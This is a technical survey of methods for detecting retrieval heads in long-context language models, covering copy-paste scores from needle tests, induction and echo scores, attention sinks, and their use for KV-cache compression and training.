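# Methods for detecting retrieval heads in long-context language models

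## Attention heads, long contexts and what a detector must decide

A retrieval head is a component of a language model that carries information from far back in a long input to the place where the model is writing its answer. Most current language models are transformers, which split text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and pass them through a stack of layers, each with a set of attention heads that move information between tokens. Llama-3.1-8B, a mid-sized open model from Meta often studied in this literature, has 1,024 attention heads. When a user pastes in a long contract and asks for the termination date, the date has to get from the middle of the contract to the end of the text, and only attention heads can move it. "Retrieval" here means retrieval from the input, not from a search engine or database. Since 2024 researchers have proposed several methods for finding retrieval heads,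 and these methods define retrieval differently.

### How a head reads and writes

The model keeps a long list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each token. This list starts as a representation of the token alone, and each layer adds its results to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe an attention head as reading from one token's residual stream and writing to another's. They stress that where the head reads is separable from what it writes.

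An attention head uses queries and keys to determine which tokens it reads from. It multiplies the current token's residual stream by a matrix W_Q to get a query, and each earlier token's residual stream by a matrix W_K to get a key. Each earlier token's score is the dot product of its key and the query, divided by the square root of the vectors' dimension. Softmax then turns the scores into attention weights, which are positive and sum to one.

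A third matrix, W_V, turns each token's residual stream into a value. The head averages these values using the attention weights, multiplies the average by the output projection, W_O, and adds the result to the current token's residual stream. If x_j is the residual stream at token j and α_j is the attention weight on that token, the head's output is W_O · Σ_j α_j · W_V x_j. After the last layer, the model scores each vocabulary entry by how well the residual stream matches a direction assigned to that entry. This score is called a logit.

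A toy head with two-number vectors shows the arithmetic, without the division by the square root. Suppose the model is about to answer a question about what to eat, the current query is (2, 1), and only three earlier tokens matter.

| Earlier token | Key | Query · key | Attention weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| start of text | (0, 1) | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 0) |
| "sandwich" | (1, 0) | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
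| "river" | (−1, 2) | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 1) |

The weighted average of the values is (0.67, 0.09). Let W_O map any pair (a, b) to (3a, b, 0), so the head adds roughly (2, 0.09, 0) to a three-number residual stream. If the vocabulary direction for "sandwich" is (1, 0, 0), the head raises that word's logit by about 2. If only W_O changes, so that it maps (a, b) to (0, b, 3a), the attention weights stay the same, with two thirds on "sandwich", but the head adds nothing to that word's logit.

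Gema, Alex and Minervini (2026), in *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*, illustrate the same gap with a question whose answer, "Yuki", has to come from a passage about the Eiffel Tower. One head puts an attention weight of 0.30 on "Eiffel Tower" but writes almost nothing in the direction of "Yuki". Another puts a weight of only 0.08 on the phrase but raises the logit of "Yuki" by 1.3. Ranking heads by attention would pick the wrong one. However, the logit calculation measures only a head's direct effect on the output and misses its effect through later layers, which also read what the head wrote.

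### Shared keys, the cache and attention sinks

The heads in a layer run in parallel and their outputs are added together, as Elhage and colleagues show by splitting W_O into one block per head, so it makes sense to score or remove heads one at a time.

Running many heads over a long text takes a lot of memory. To generate each token, a model needs the keys and values of all earlier tokens, which it stores in the KV cache. In *DuoAttention*, Xiao, Tang and colleagues (2024) put the cache of Llama-3-8B at 137 GB for a million tokens, more than an 80 GB graphics processor can hold. The figure follows from the model's dimensions. The model has 32 layers, with 8 sets of keys and values per layer, 128 numbers in each key and each value, and 2 bytes per number, so each token takes up 131,072 bytes.

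Llama-3-8B has 32 heads per layer but only 8 sets of keys and values because it uses grouped-query attention. In ordinary multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values. *GQA* (Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues, 2023) instead divides the query heads into groups, each sharing one set, known as a KV head. On a large T5 model, using 8 groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, while the average score on summarization, translation and question answering barely changed (47.2 to 47.1). Most recent models have adopted this design, according to *HydraHead* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2026). Grouping complicates detection because query heads in one group can attend to quite different places, but shortening the stored context for one of them shortens it for the whole group.

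Softmax makes attention weights sum to one even when nothing in the text is relevant, and models tend to put the surplus on the first few tokens, which matters for anyone measuring attention. Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) named these tokens attention sinks in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*. In their test, Llama-2-13B processed a 65,000-token book with a cache of only the latest 1,024 tokens, and its perplexity (a measure of prediction error, lower being better) was 5,158. With the first 4 tokens and the latest 1,020, it was 5.40. Replacing those 4 tokens with line breaks gave 5.60, so their position matters far more than their meaning. Attention restricted to the first few and the most recent tokens is now called streaming attention.

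Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) found in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that almost 80% of all attention in a typical prompt to Llama 405B goes to the first token. In a head they examined in Google's Gemma 7B, the first token had the smallest value vector, so attending to it adds very little to the head's output. The start-of-text row in the table above works the same way. A head that attends mostly to such a token, called an attention sink, is nearly inactive, and a retrieval head may be in that state for most of an ordinary text. A detector therefore has to test heads on inputs that call for retrieval.

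### The needle test

The usual way to elicit retrieval is the needle-in-a-haystack test, or needle test. Greg Kamradt opened a code repository for it, *Needle In A Haystack*, in November 2023. The tester hides a short statement (the needle) in a long, unrelated text, asks the model for it, and repeats this with different text lengths and needle depths. One widely used needle is the statement that the best thing to do in San Francisco is eat a sandwich in Dolores Park.

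The needle must be something the model could not already know, because otherwise a correct answer doesn't show that the model read it in the context. *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?* (2026) therefore hides a passphrase of five random characters in public-domain books, at five depths and at context lengths from 1,024 to 8,192 tokens.

The needle-in-a-haystack test is now too easy to distinguish most current models. The *Sabiá-4 Technical Report* (2026) reports that most of them score above 98%. In *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* (2026), one Tencent model's score neared its ceiling after 20 billion tokens of long-context training and stayed at 100% beyond 50 billion, although perplexity on the answer, a finer measure, tracked later performance better. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) argues that a near-perfect score overstates how reliably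 a model recalls its input, because the needle, an artificial sentence about a "magic number", stands out from the surrounding text.

A high pass rate helps in finding heads because nearly every trial yields a correct answer to trace. The conspicuous needle is a bigger concern, because the heads that suffice to retrieve a sentence that stands out may not be the ones a model needs when the evidence resembles the surrounding text.

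### From copying networks to retrieval heads

The idea of a dedicated copying mechanism is older than transformers. CopyNet, from the era of recurrent networks, was in effect a single attention head that copied tokens from input to output. Elhage and colleagues found a similar mechanism in transformers, which had emerged in training without being designed, and called it an induction head. If a text contains the token A followed by B, and A appears again, an induction head attends to the B that followed the earlier A and makes B more likely as the next token. It depends on a head in an earlier layer that copies into each token a record of the token before it. The induction head then attends to a token whose record matches the current token.

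*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) gives a definition of induction heads that works on large models. When the model is shown a repeated sequence of random tokens, an induction head must attend to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence, and its output must raise that token's logit.

The same group relied on ablation, which means disabling a component and seeing which abilities the model loses, and ran more than 50,000 such trials on heads. To disable a head, *From Interpretability to Performance* (Ma and Okazaki, 2026) sets its part of W_O to zero, so its output never reaches the rest of the model. Gema and colleagues instead replace the head's query with an average over sample prompts, which keeps the inputs to later layers closer to normal. A related technique, activation patching, replaces the head's output with the output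 it produced on a slightly edited input that has a different answer. Because disabling any heads can hurt a model, researchers usually disable the same number of other heads for comparison.

In April 2024, Wu, Wang and colleagues published *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*. Inspired by CopyNet and induction heads, they guessed that some heads perform a conditional copy-paste, fetching the tokens that a question calls for. They ran needle tests on models from four families and counted how often each head attended to the needle token the model was producing. They called the heads with high scores retrieval heads.

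### What people want the heads for

Wu and colleagues wanted to explain when a model answers from its input and when it makes up an answer. When they masked the top retrieval heads, a model asked about San Francisco recommended going to the beach, a fluent answer with no basis in the text. When a model made up an answer without masking, its retrieval heads mostly attended to the first token, which acts as an attention sink.

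Engineers have a more practical reason to find retrieval heads. If only some heads use the distant context, the rest can use streaming attention, which needs only a small, constant cache. In *DuoAttention*, Xiao and colleagues cut memory use this way by up to 2.55 times in models with ordinary multi-head attention and up to 1.67 times in models with grouped-query attention. Tan and colleagues went further and rebuilt the model to keep full attention only in the heads that matter for retrieval. The other heads use linear attention, which needs less computation and has a fixed-size memory.

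Retrieval heads can also be used for search. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) places a question and a set of passages in one prompt and ranks the passages by the attention they receive from the question. On BEIR, a standard collection of search tasks, 16 selected heads of Llama-3.1-8B averaged 49.7 points, compared with 48.5 for an earlier method that used every head. More recently, Ma and Okazaki train a model to prefer its normal answers over those it gives with its retrieval heads disabled, and *Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* (2026) counts retrieval heads to compare model designs.

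These uses depend on different properties of a head. Explaining a correct answer requires knowing whether the head copied it and whether the model would have failed without that head. Ranking passages requires only that the head attend to the evidence, because the ranking uses the attention weights directly and ignores the head's output. Saving memory requires knowing whether removing the head's access to distant context would degrade the model's output.

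The answers can differ for the same head. Disabling the head that records the preceding token for an induction head should badly impair the induction head, so an ablation would mark it as important. Yet it reads only one token back, so its cache could be cut to almost nothing. A head can also copy the needle accurately and still be dispensable because other heads copy the same words; Wu and colleagues saw retrieval heads compensate for one another in this way. The head that attended strongly to "Eiffel Tower" might do well at ranking passages while contributing nothing directly to the answer.

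### Measure, data and cut

Every detector combines a measure, a set of inputs on which to compute it, and a rule for deciding which heads count as retrieval heads. Papers tend to present the three as a single method, so when two methods disagree, it is hard to tell which part is responsible.

| Detector | What it measures | On which data | Where the cut falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Needle tokens the head copies | About 600 needle tests, 1,000 to 50,000 tokens long | Average score of 0.1 |
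| Ma and Okazaki | The same | Needle tests up to 5,000 tokens | 0.1 for Llama-3.1, 0.05 for Qwen3 and Olmo-3 |
| Zhang and colleagues | Attention from the question to the evidence | 70 questions about long chat histories | Top 16 heads, or 32 in a 70-billion-parameter model |
| Xiao and colleagues, *DuoAttention* | Change in the model's output when a KV head loses distant context | Ten random 32-word passkeys hidden in book text | A chosen share of KV heads, such as a quarter or a half |
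| Gema and colleagues | What the head writes toward the answer | Needle tests whose answer need not share words with the needle | Ranking only; tests use the top 5, top 50 and so on |

Which heads a detector finds depends on what it measures. Counting copied tokens misses heads that retrieve a paraphrase, and it doesn't work when the needle is an image, so *Can Retrieval Heads See Images?* (2026) measures attention from the question to the image. In *DuoAttention*, Xiao and colleagues object to all measures based on attention alone because they ignore the value vectors and the effect on the final output.

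*DuoAttention* uses synthetic passkeys as data because most tokens in natural text are predictable from their neighbors, so ordinary next-word prediction hardly exercises long-range retrieval. Zhang and colleagues use realistic material because natural distractors show which heads can tell relevant text from merely similar text. These reasons are compatible, since the objection to plain next-word prediction doesn't apply to questions with labeled evidence, which require retrieval even when the surrounding text is natural.

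The threshold for counting a head as a retrieval head gets the least attention. Ma and Okazaki tune it, and their threshold for two model families is half as high as for the third. A fixed threshold at least lets the number of heads vary between models. Taking the top 16 returns 16 heads even from a model that cannot retrieve, so a ranking can identify the best candidates but can't show how many retrieval heads there are. The often repeated claim that fewer than 5% of heads are retrieval heads comes from a score based on counting copied tokens, with a threshold of 0.1.

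## Scoring heads by the tokens they copy from a hidden sentence

Wu and colleagues built that score on the needle test. While the model writes its reply, always taking the most probable next token, they check at every step which input token each attention head weights most heavily. They count a head as copying a token if that input token is in the needle and is identical to the token the model is writing.

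If k is the needle and g_h is the set of tokens that head h copies from it during the reply, the head's score for that run is

|g_h ∩ k| / |k|

which is the share of the needle that the head copied. A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues call this the retrieval score, but other detectors also measure retrieval, so "copy-paste score" is a clearer name.

Each head's score is averaged over 600 runs per model to get a stable figure. The runs use three sets, each with its own question, hidden sentence and unrelated text. A manual check confirms that the model can't answer the questions from what it already knows. Each set is run at 20 text lengths between 1,000 and 50,000 tokens, with the hidden sentence at 10 depths for each length. A head with an average score above 0.1 counts as a retrieval head.

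### A worked example

In this example, the needle is "eat a sandwich in the park on a sunny day", each word is one token, and the model repeats the needle word for word. The table shows which token each of three invented heads attends to most at each step. A check mark means the head has copied the token.

| Token written | Head A | Head B | Head C |
|---|---|---|---|
| eat | eat ✓ | start of text | first "a" |
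| a | a ✓ | start of text | first "a" ✓ |
| sandwich | sandwich ✓ | sandwich ✓ | first "a" |
| in | in ✓ | start of text | first "a" |
| the | the ✓ | start of text | first "a" |
| park | park ✓ | park ✓ | first "a" |
| on | park | start of text | first "a" |
| a | a ✓ | start of text | first "a" ✓ |
| sunny | sunny ✓ | start of text | first "a" |
| day | day ✓ | start of text | first "a" |
| Score | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

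Head A is the kind of head the method is meant to find. It misses only "on", because at that step it is still attending to "park".

Suppose head B puts at least 0.35 of its attention on the right word at each of ten steps, but at eight of them it puts 0.40 on the start of the text, which acts as an attention sink. Only the most-attended token counts, so head B gets no more credit for those eight steps than a head that put no attention on the needle.

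Head C attends to the first "a" in the needle at every generation step. It gets credit both times the model generates "a", even though the second "a" comes six words later in the needle, because the rule compares only the tokens, not their positions. Head C retrieves nothing, yet it gets the same score as head B and passes the 0.1 threshold on this run.

The table counts every step at which a head copies a token. Strictly, a set would contain "a" only once, which would lower head A's score to 0.8 and head C's to 0.1. Wu and colleagues also describe the score as a frequency, which fits the step count better.

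### The preprint, the published paper and the code

The final version of the paper, published at ICLR 2025, uses the same detection rule as the 2024 preprint. Its formula, |g_h| / |k|, omits the preprint's intersection, but the scores are the same because g_h contains only needle tokens.

Between the preprint by Wu and colleagues and the published paper, the claims changed more than the method. The preprint describes retrieval heads as performing a conditional copy-paste, and the published abstract adds paraphrase. The share of heads scoring above 0.5 is less than 5% in one preprint caption and less than 1% in the published caption. The preprint gives both 12 and 13 as the number of always-active heads in a Llama-2 model, while the published paper keeps 12.

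The published version adds two stability checks. In Llama-2-7B-80K, the ranking of the top heads fluctuates over the first runs and then mostly settles. In Mistral 7B, using 100 needles instead of 10 does not change which heads are detected. The needle check matters because the main procedure uses only three needles. Each needle appears in 200 runs that vary in length and depth but not in wording, so averaging over those runs would not remove head C's credit for "a". More varied needles would reduce this kind of error, though Wu and colleagues report the comparison for only one model.

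Ecosyste.ms' *Retrieval Head* (2024), a catalog page for the released code, reproduces the code's instructions. The example command covers lengths from 0 to 50,000 tokens and runs on one 80 GB graphics processor. For faster detection, the instructions suggest stopping at 5,000 tokens, because a few samples reliably find "some of the strongest retrieval heads". This does not guarantee finding every head that scores above 0.1, since a small sample is most likely to misclassify heads close to the threshold. Ma and Okazaki used the short setting for all their models, and detection took under two hours of processor time, including the step that disables the heads.

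The code records attention only while the model generates its reply. It processes the prompt with FlashAttention, a fast routine that doesn't return attention weights, then switches to ordinary attention for the reply. This makes 50,000-token tests practical, but it leaves out anything the heads do while the model processes the prompt.

### How often a head copies, and how much

Wu and colleagues scored 11 models from the Llama-2, Mistral, Yi and Qwen1.5 families and found retrieval heads in all of them. Four were base models, and most of the others were variants with longer context windows, more parameters or chat training. The set also included Mixtral 8x7B, which was probably derived from Mistral 7B and is a mixture-of-experts model, meaning it uses only part of its network for each token.

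Another measure is activation frequency, the share of runs in which a head copies at least one needle token. In Llama-2-7B-80K, 12 heads had an activation frequency of 1, meaning they copied at least one in every run, as did 36 heads in Yi-6B-200K.

A head can have a high activation frequency and a low copy-paste score. A head that copies one token of a ten-token needle in every run has an activation frequency of 1 and a score of 0.1. A head that copies the whole needle in one run out of ten, and nothing in the others, also scores 0.1, but its activation frequency is 0.1. Wu and colleagues explain their threshold as copying in at least 10% of test cases, which describes the second head but not the first, since the first copies a token in every run.

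The released scores for Llama-2-7B-80K show how far the two measures differ. According to the page on Ecosyste.ms, the best head (layer 16, head 19) scores 0.94, the next five score 0.92, 0.80, 0.62, 0.61 and 0.56, the seventh scores 0.46, and the tenth scores 0.40. At least half of the 12 always-active heads therefore copy less than half of the needle on average. Wu and colleagues observed that some heads copy the whole San Francisco sentence, while others respond only to a phrase such as "in Dolores Park".

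Activation frequency also has a weakness, because a single match is enough to count a head as active in a run. Head C in the example would be active in every run in which the model wrote "a". Frequency alone doesn't show which tokens the always-active heads copy, so it can't rule out that they are like Head C.

### The same heads before and after further training

The scores are stable when a model undergoes further training. In the published paper, the correlation between head scores is 0.84 for Llama-2-7B and its 80K version, 0.87 for Qwen1.5-14B and its chat version, and 0.91 for Mistral 7B and Mixtral. Most heads score at or near zero, so a high value here mainly means that the same few heads stand out in both models. (The paper calls the coefficients Spearman in one sentence and Pearson in the next. A Spearman coefficient compares ranks and would depend more on the many low-scoring heads.)

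Between families, the correlations range from −0.02 to 0.04. Wu and colleagues attribute this to differences in pretraining, but the correlations would probably be near zero anyway, because the numbering of heads within a layer is arbitrary. Swapping two heads, along with their parts of W_O, doesn't change the model's behavior. Head 19 in layer 16 of Llama doesn't correspond to head 19 in layer 16 of Mistral, so two families could retrieve in the same way and still show no correlation.

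Later studies support the finding within model families. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* followed Tencent's Hunyuan-A13B through 200 billion tokens of long-context training. Of its 30 highest-scoring heads, 24 were the same after the first 20 billion tokens. After that, neighboring checkpoints shared 28 or 29 of the 30.

*Head Dimension Matters in Language Models for Long-Context Retrieval* compares three designs of a 0.6-billion-parameter model that divide the same attention budget into many narrow heads or a few wide ones. The table shows how many heads scored at least 0.1, averaged over three training runs per design.

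| Numbers per head | Heads tested | Before long-context training | After | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 96 | 4.0 | 7.0 | 4.0 |
| 256 | 48 | 8.3 | 8.3 | 8.0 |
| 512 | 24 | 5.0 | 6.3 | 5.0 |

Nearly every head on the earlier list was still there at the end. (The earlier models had trained on texts of 4,096 tokens, so the researchers sharpened their attention artificially to test them on longer ones.)

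The same researchers then repeated the long-context training with the matrices W_Q, W_K, W_V and W_O frozen. The counts were almost the same, at 7.0, 8.0 and 5.7. In the narrow-head design, heads crossed the threshold even though their own matrices had not changed, presumably because other parts of the model had changed their inputs. A copy-paste score therefore describes how a head behaves inside a particular model and can't be worked out from the head's matrices alone.

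### What the score misses

A correct answer that paraphrases the needle lowers every head's score. If the model replies "have a sandwich in the park", it writes only five of the needle's ten tokens, so no head can score above 0.5. A head that attended to "eat" while the model wrote "have" gets no credit for that token, although it may have supplied the meaning. A change in capitalization can also break the match, since "Park" and "park" are usually different tokens.

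The published claim that retrieval heads also paraphrase rests on examples in which the model garbles its rewording of an invented passage once 100 of these heads are disabled. These examples suggest that some heads that copy also help with rewording. But Wu and colleagues select heads by copying, so their method would miss a head that retrieves only when the wording changes, and finding such heads requires a different score.

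The score also doesn't measure what a head writes. Head A would still score 0.9 even if it contributed almost nothing to the answer, like the "Eiffel Tower" head that Gema and colleagues describe.

Some retrieval may finish before the model begins its reply. While the model processes the question, one head could copy "sandwich" from the needle to the question's last token, and another head could read it from there when the answer begins. Neither head would get credit, because the code doesn't record attention during the question and the second head attends to a token outside the needle. Zhang and colleagues measure attention at this earlier stage instead.

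When the model answers incorrectly, it writes few needle tokens, so every head scores close to zero, even those that attended to the right place. The paper doesn't specify whether the average includes these failed runs. If it does, a head's score partly depends on how well the rest of the model performs. This could matter most for the original Llama-2-7B, which has a context window of only 4,000 tokens, because the paper gives a single range of input lengths, 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, for all models.

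Finally, an induction head could score well without using the question. Once the model has written "eat", the rest of the reply repeats text from the prompt, which an induction head can follow word by word to the end of the needle. The head might go wrong after the second "a", where it could attend to "sandwich" instead of "sunny", but it would still score about as high as head A. Only the start of the reply clearly depends on the question. Wu and colleagues acknowledge the close connection with induction heads, but distinguish their work from that of Olsson and colleagues by model size and the tasks studied. They don't measure how much of the copying an induction head could explain.

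### Comparing and monitoring models

Later researchers mostly keep the rule for counting a copy and use it to compare models. In *When Long Helps Short*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a long-context version of Llama-3-8B separately on short texts (UltraChat) and long texts (ChatQA2). Largely the same heads were active in both resulting models, but the total score over all heads was 16.94 in the long-text model and 15.39 in the short-text model. Among heads scoring above 0.1, 35 scored higher in the long-text model and 11 scored higher in the short-text model.

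Zheng and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning on long texts improves retrieval. In a separate test, consistent with this, they moved the attention matrices of the long-text model into the short-text model, whose accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, rose from 54.7% to 67.8%. However, the two fine-tuning datasets differ in content as well as length, so text length may not be the cause of either result.

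Two studies use a modified version of the score to monitor long-context training. They append the correct answer to the prompt and check, for each answer token, whether the head's most-attended token is the same token in the needle. This method, called teacher forcing, makes failed runs impossible and works on base models, which often don't follow instructions. But a head can get credit for copying an answer that the model would never have produced.

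In the Hunyuan-A13B study, both the number of retrieval heads and the average score of the initial ones rose during training. *Revealing the Learning Dynamics of Long-Context Continual Pre-training* recommends using such measures to track progress because they need no fine-tuning or benchmark runs. The average score had a mean correlation of 0.79 with three long-context benchmarks. Perplexity on the needle's answer, which is simpler to compute, had a slightly stronger mean absolute correlation of 0.82. These correlations come from six checkpoints, and any two quantities that improve steadily during training will correlate. For one of the three benchmarks, neither correlation was statistically significant.

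Qiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Stop Long-Context Continual Pre-Training Too Early*, found that the score can stop rising too soon. They trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model on about 100 billion tokens of long-context data and computed the score on 2,400 single-needle questions. After about 4 billion tokens, 10 heads scored above 0.1. Their average score rose quickly at first but levelled off after about 25 billion tokens, and the number of heads above 0.1 reached only 13 or 14.

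The model itself kept improving on RULER, a set of synthetic long-context tests. Between 4 billion and 100 billion tokens, its score rose from 51 to 71 on a task with many similar needles and from 19 to 45 on a task that asks for several needles at once. Its score on the easiest single-needle task was at the ceiling throughout. The heads had probably already learned to copy an unmistakable sentence, and the later gains probably came from choosing among competing sentences, which a single-needle score doesn't test. Qiao and colleagues therefore advise against using retrieval-head scores alone to decide when training is complete.

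### Steering training with the score

Ma and Okazaki use the score to choose which heads to disable, then train the model to prefer its normal answers over the ones it gives with those heads disabled. The model wrote both kinds of answer in response to ordinary chat requests. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, 40 heads scored above the threshold, compared with 79 in Qwen3-8B.

In Llama, the copy-paste scores of the 40 selected heads rose by 0.051 on average, compared with 0.001 for the other heads. The requests averaged only 64 tokens, so the training strengthened copying from long texts without using any. On HELMET, a collection of long-context tasks, the model's score at 128,000 tokens rose from 46.40 to 48.68. When Ma and Okazaki instead disabled 40 random heads that were not retrieval heads, the score rose to 47.19, about a third of that gain.

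The choice of heads made much less difference in Qwen3, where the score rose from 44.73 to 45.62 with the retrieval heads and to 45.48 with the control heads. Ma and Okazaki trained each model once, so a gap of 0.14 could easily be chance. They also picked the threshold for each model by comparing results on HELMET itself, which favors their method over the controls. They attribute the weaker effect to Qwen3 spreading retrieval over more heads, so that the intact heads make up for the disabled ones and the damaged answers are less useful as a contrast.

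Models that reason before answering pose a further problem, because the needle test assumes that the model answers directly. If a model first quotes the needle in its reasoning and then copies the answer from there, the detector does not credit the head that does the final copying, because that head attends to a token outside the needle. Ma and Okazaki switched off reasoning in Qwen3 while computing the scores but left it on for Olmo-3-7B-Think, which gained less from the training than the version without reasoning. They suspect that less accurate detection may be one cause.

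## Scoring heads by induction patterns on repeated text

Olsson and colleagues test for induction heads by showing the model a sequence of random tokens twice, with no question, needle or correct answer. The test also helps researchers judge how much of a copy-paste score a head could earn without using the question.

The induction score, also known as the prefix-matching score, is the average attention a head sends from each token in the second copy to the token that came next the first time. For a sequence of N tokens shown twice, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, write it as

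I = 1/(N − 1) · Σ a(i, i − N + 1), with i running from N + 1 to 2N − 1

where a(i, j) is the attention weight from position i to position j. A head that always puts all its attention on the right token scores 1.

With five tokens, the input is A B C D E A B C D E. The second B is at position 7, so its target is position 7 − 5 + 1 = 3, which holds C. The sum skips the final E because the token after the first E is in the second copy. The table gives the weights for a hypothetical head.

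| Token in the second copy | Token that came next | Attention to it | Earlier copy of the same token | Attention to it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (position 6) | B (2) | 0.6 | A (1) | 0.1 |
| B (7) | C (3) | 0.8 | B (2) | 0.1 |
| C (8) | D (4) | 0.9 | C (3) | 0.0 |
| D (9) | E (5) | 0.7 | D (4) | 0.2 |
| Average | | 0.75 | | 0.10 |

This head has an induction score of 0.75.

Random tokens keep ordinary word statistics out of the measurement, as *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory* (2024) points out. The test can use them because no part of the induction circuit depends on what a token means. *What Survives the Reset* (2026) therefore applies the test even to models with newly initialized token representations.

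### Attention to the earlier copy itself

The last column of the table gives a second score, the average attention to the earlier copy of the current token. Its formula replaces i − N + 1 with i − N. *RazorAttention* (Tang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) calls heads with a high second score "echo heads", and they are also known as duplicate-token heads.

The two targets are one token apart, and the literature often confuses them. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy and Stagewise Development in Transformers* (2024) uses the name "prefix matching score" for attention to the earlier copy. Olsson and colleagues describe their evaluator as measuring attention to tokens before the earlier copy, rather than the token after it. Tang and colleagues make the same error in their written definition, although their illustration shows the correct target. Comparing published scores therefore requires checking which token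 position each score uses.

### Why an induction head passes the copy test

Suppose a model is repeating a needle word for word and has just written the needle's token number t. An induction head finds the earlier copy of that token in the needle and attends to the token after it, number t + 1. This attended token lies in the needle and is identical to the token the model writes next, so it meets both of Wu and colleagues' conditions for a copy.

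An echo head attends to token t in the needle. This token differs from the one the model is writing, unless the needle contains the same token twice in a row. An echo head can therefore put all its attention on the needle and still have a copy-paste score near zero.

The scores also differ in that the induction score averages attention weights, while the copy-paste score considers only the most-attended token. Let f be the share of steps at which a head puts more than half its attention on the induction target. Its induction score I can't exceed f + (1 − f)/2, so f is at least 2I − 1. A head with an induction score of 0.98 must therefore attend most to the target in at least 96% of steps. At a score of 0.3, the bound is negative and gives no information. A head that always puts 0.3 of its attention on the target would never pass the copy test if the other 0.7 went to an attention sink, but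 would pass every time if the rest were spread thinly.

A needle test is also harder for an induction head than a random sequence. The word "the" probably appears more than a thousand times in a haystack of 50,000 tokens, and a head that matched only one token would not favor the occurrence in the needle. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured whether heads use longer matches by running all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B on novels. Tokens that followed a one-token match drew 1.7 times as much attention as was typical at their distance, compared with 3.8 times after a two-token match and 4.6 times after a match of three or more tokens. For one head (layer 18, head 0), the figures were 21, 176 and 147. Such a head can probably locate the needle once the model has written two or three words of it.

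A head can pass the copy test without matching text at all, so passing it doesn't imply a high induction score. Oskin identified 13 heads whose attention best predicted the model's next word by copying, and equates them with Wu and colleagues' retrieval heads. Sometimes these heads correctly attended to a different place from the one with the longest text match. In about 80% of those cases, the words just before the place they attended to had nothing in common with the words just before the current one. For example, the heads completed "to pay the" with "coach", copied from "to tell the coach" earlier in the same scene. An induction score can't detect this ability because it is measured on random text, which contains no scenes.

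Four of Oskin's 13 heads also attend more to the earlier copy of the current word than to the word after that copy. If they behave the same way in a needle test, they would get low copy-paste scores, so not all 13 would be retrieval heads in Wu and colleagues' sense. Measured correlations, covered later, show how closely the two rankings agree in practice.

### Choosing which heads keep a full cache

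Tang and colleagues use the two scores to save memory. They feed the model about 2,500 random tokens repeated four times and rank all its heads. The top 14% by induction score and the top 1% by echo score keep their full KV cache. Every other head keeps the first 4 tokens and the most recent 4,000 tokens or fifth of the text, whichever is longer. A single "compensation token" with the average key and value of the dropped tokens replaces them. On a long text, this leaves 0.15 + 0.85 × 0.2 = 0.32 of the cache, which matches the reported compression of 3.125 times.

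The clearest test of the selection uses MultiFieldQA-en, a set of questions about long documents. In that test, heads outside the protected group kept only the latest 4,000 tokens.

| Heads with a full cache | Score |
|---|---|
| All | 46.94 |
| Selected heads | 45.48 |
| Random heads | 40.70 |
| None | 40.81 |

Protecting random heads gained nothing, while protecting the selected heads recovered most of the loss.

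The complete method also did well on LongBench, a larger collection of long-context tasks, where the average score fell only from 36.03 to 35.87 in Qwen1.5-7B-Chat and from 35.44 to 34.86 in Llama-3-8B-Instruct. With streaming attention in every head, the averages were 17.00 and 9.86. These results also depend on the compensation token, which Tang and colleagues found to be critical, so they don't isolate the effect of the choice of heads. Results for a third model, Baichuan2-13B, don't test induction scores. Its position encoding, ALiBi, subtracts a penalty that grows with distance, so the researchers calculated each head's reach from its weights instead.

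The 14% share came from needle tests on Qwen1.5-7B-Chat. With 1% echo heads and 5% induction heads, the score was 69.54%. It rose to 78.40% with 8% induction heads, 84.55% with 11% and 86.59% with 14%, compared with 87.05% for the full cache. Because the gains shrink gradually, with no sharp break between retrieval heads and the rest, 14% is a chosen cutoff rather than a count of retrieval heads.

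Echo heads make up only 1% of heads, but adding them clearly improved needle-test results in Llama-2-7B-80K. The copy test would miss these heads. Tang and colleagues suggest that induction heads may depend on echo heads. But the known induction circuit depends on a head that reads one token back, which doesn't need distant tokens in the cache, so the benefit still lacks a good explanation.

The rule saves less memory under grouped-query attention. In Llama-3-8B, four heads share each cache, and Tang and colleagues keep the whole cache if any of the four qualifies. If the selected 15% of heads were scattered at random, about 48% of the groups would contain at least one, and compression would drop to about 1.7 times. In preliminary experiments for *BOSCH*, Ghaddar, Kobyzev and colleagues (2026) found that averaging the scores within a group worked better than taking the highest.

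### Measuring only how far back a head attends

Attention-distance profiling is a simpler approach that measures how far back a head attends and ignores which token it attends to. One version, which Ghaddar and colleagues adapted from research on older models, measures the share of attention that falls within a recent window. Another, in *Inference-time Alignment via Sparse Junction Steering* (2026), computes the average distance, Σ a(t, s) · (t − s), over the tokens of a reply and treats the 30% of heads with the longest distances as long-range.

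Attention sinks distort both measures. If a head at position 10,000 puts 0.9 of its attention on the first token, its average distance is at least 9,000 tokens, even though it is nearly inactive. *Unveiling Simplicities of Attention* (Donhauser, Arnal and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by counting the first 16 tokens and the latest 112 as local. It calls a head local at a given step if at least 60% of its attention falls on those 128 tokens.

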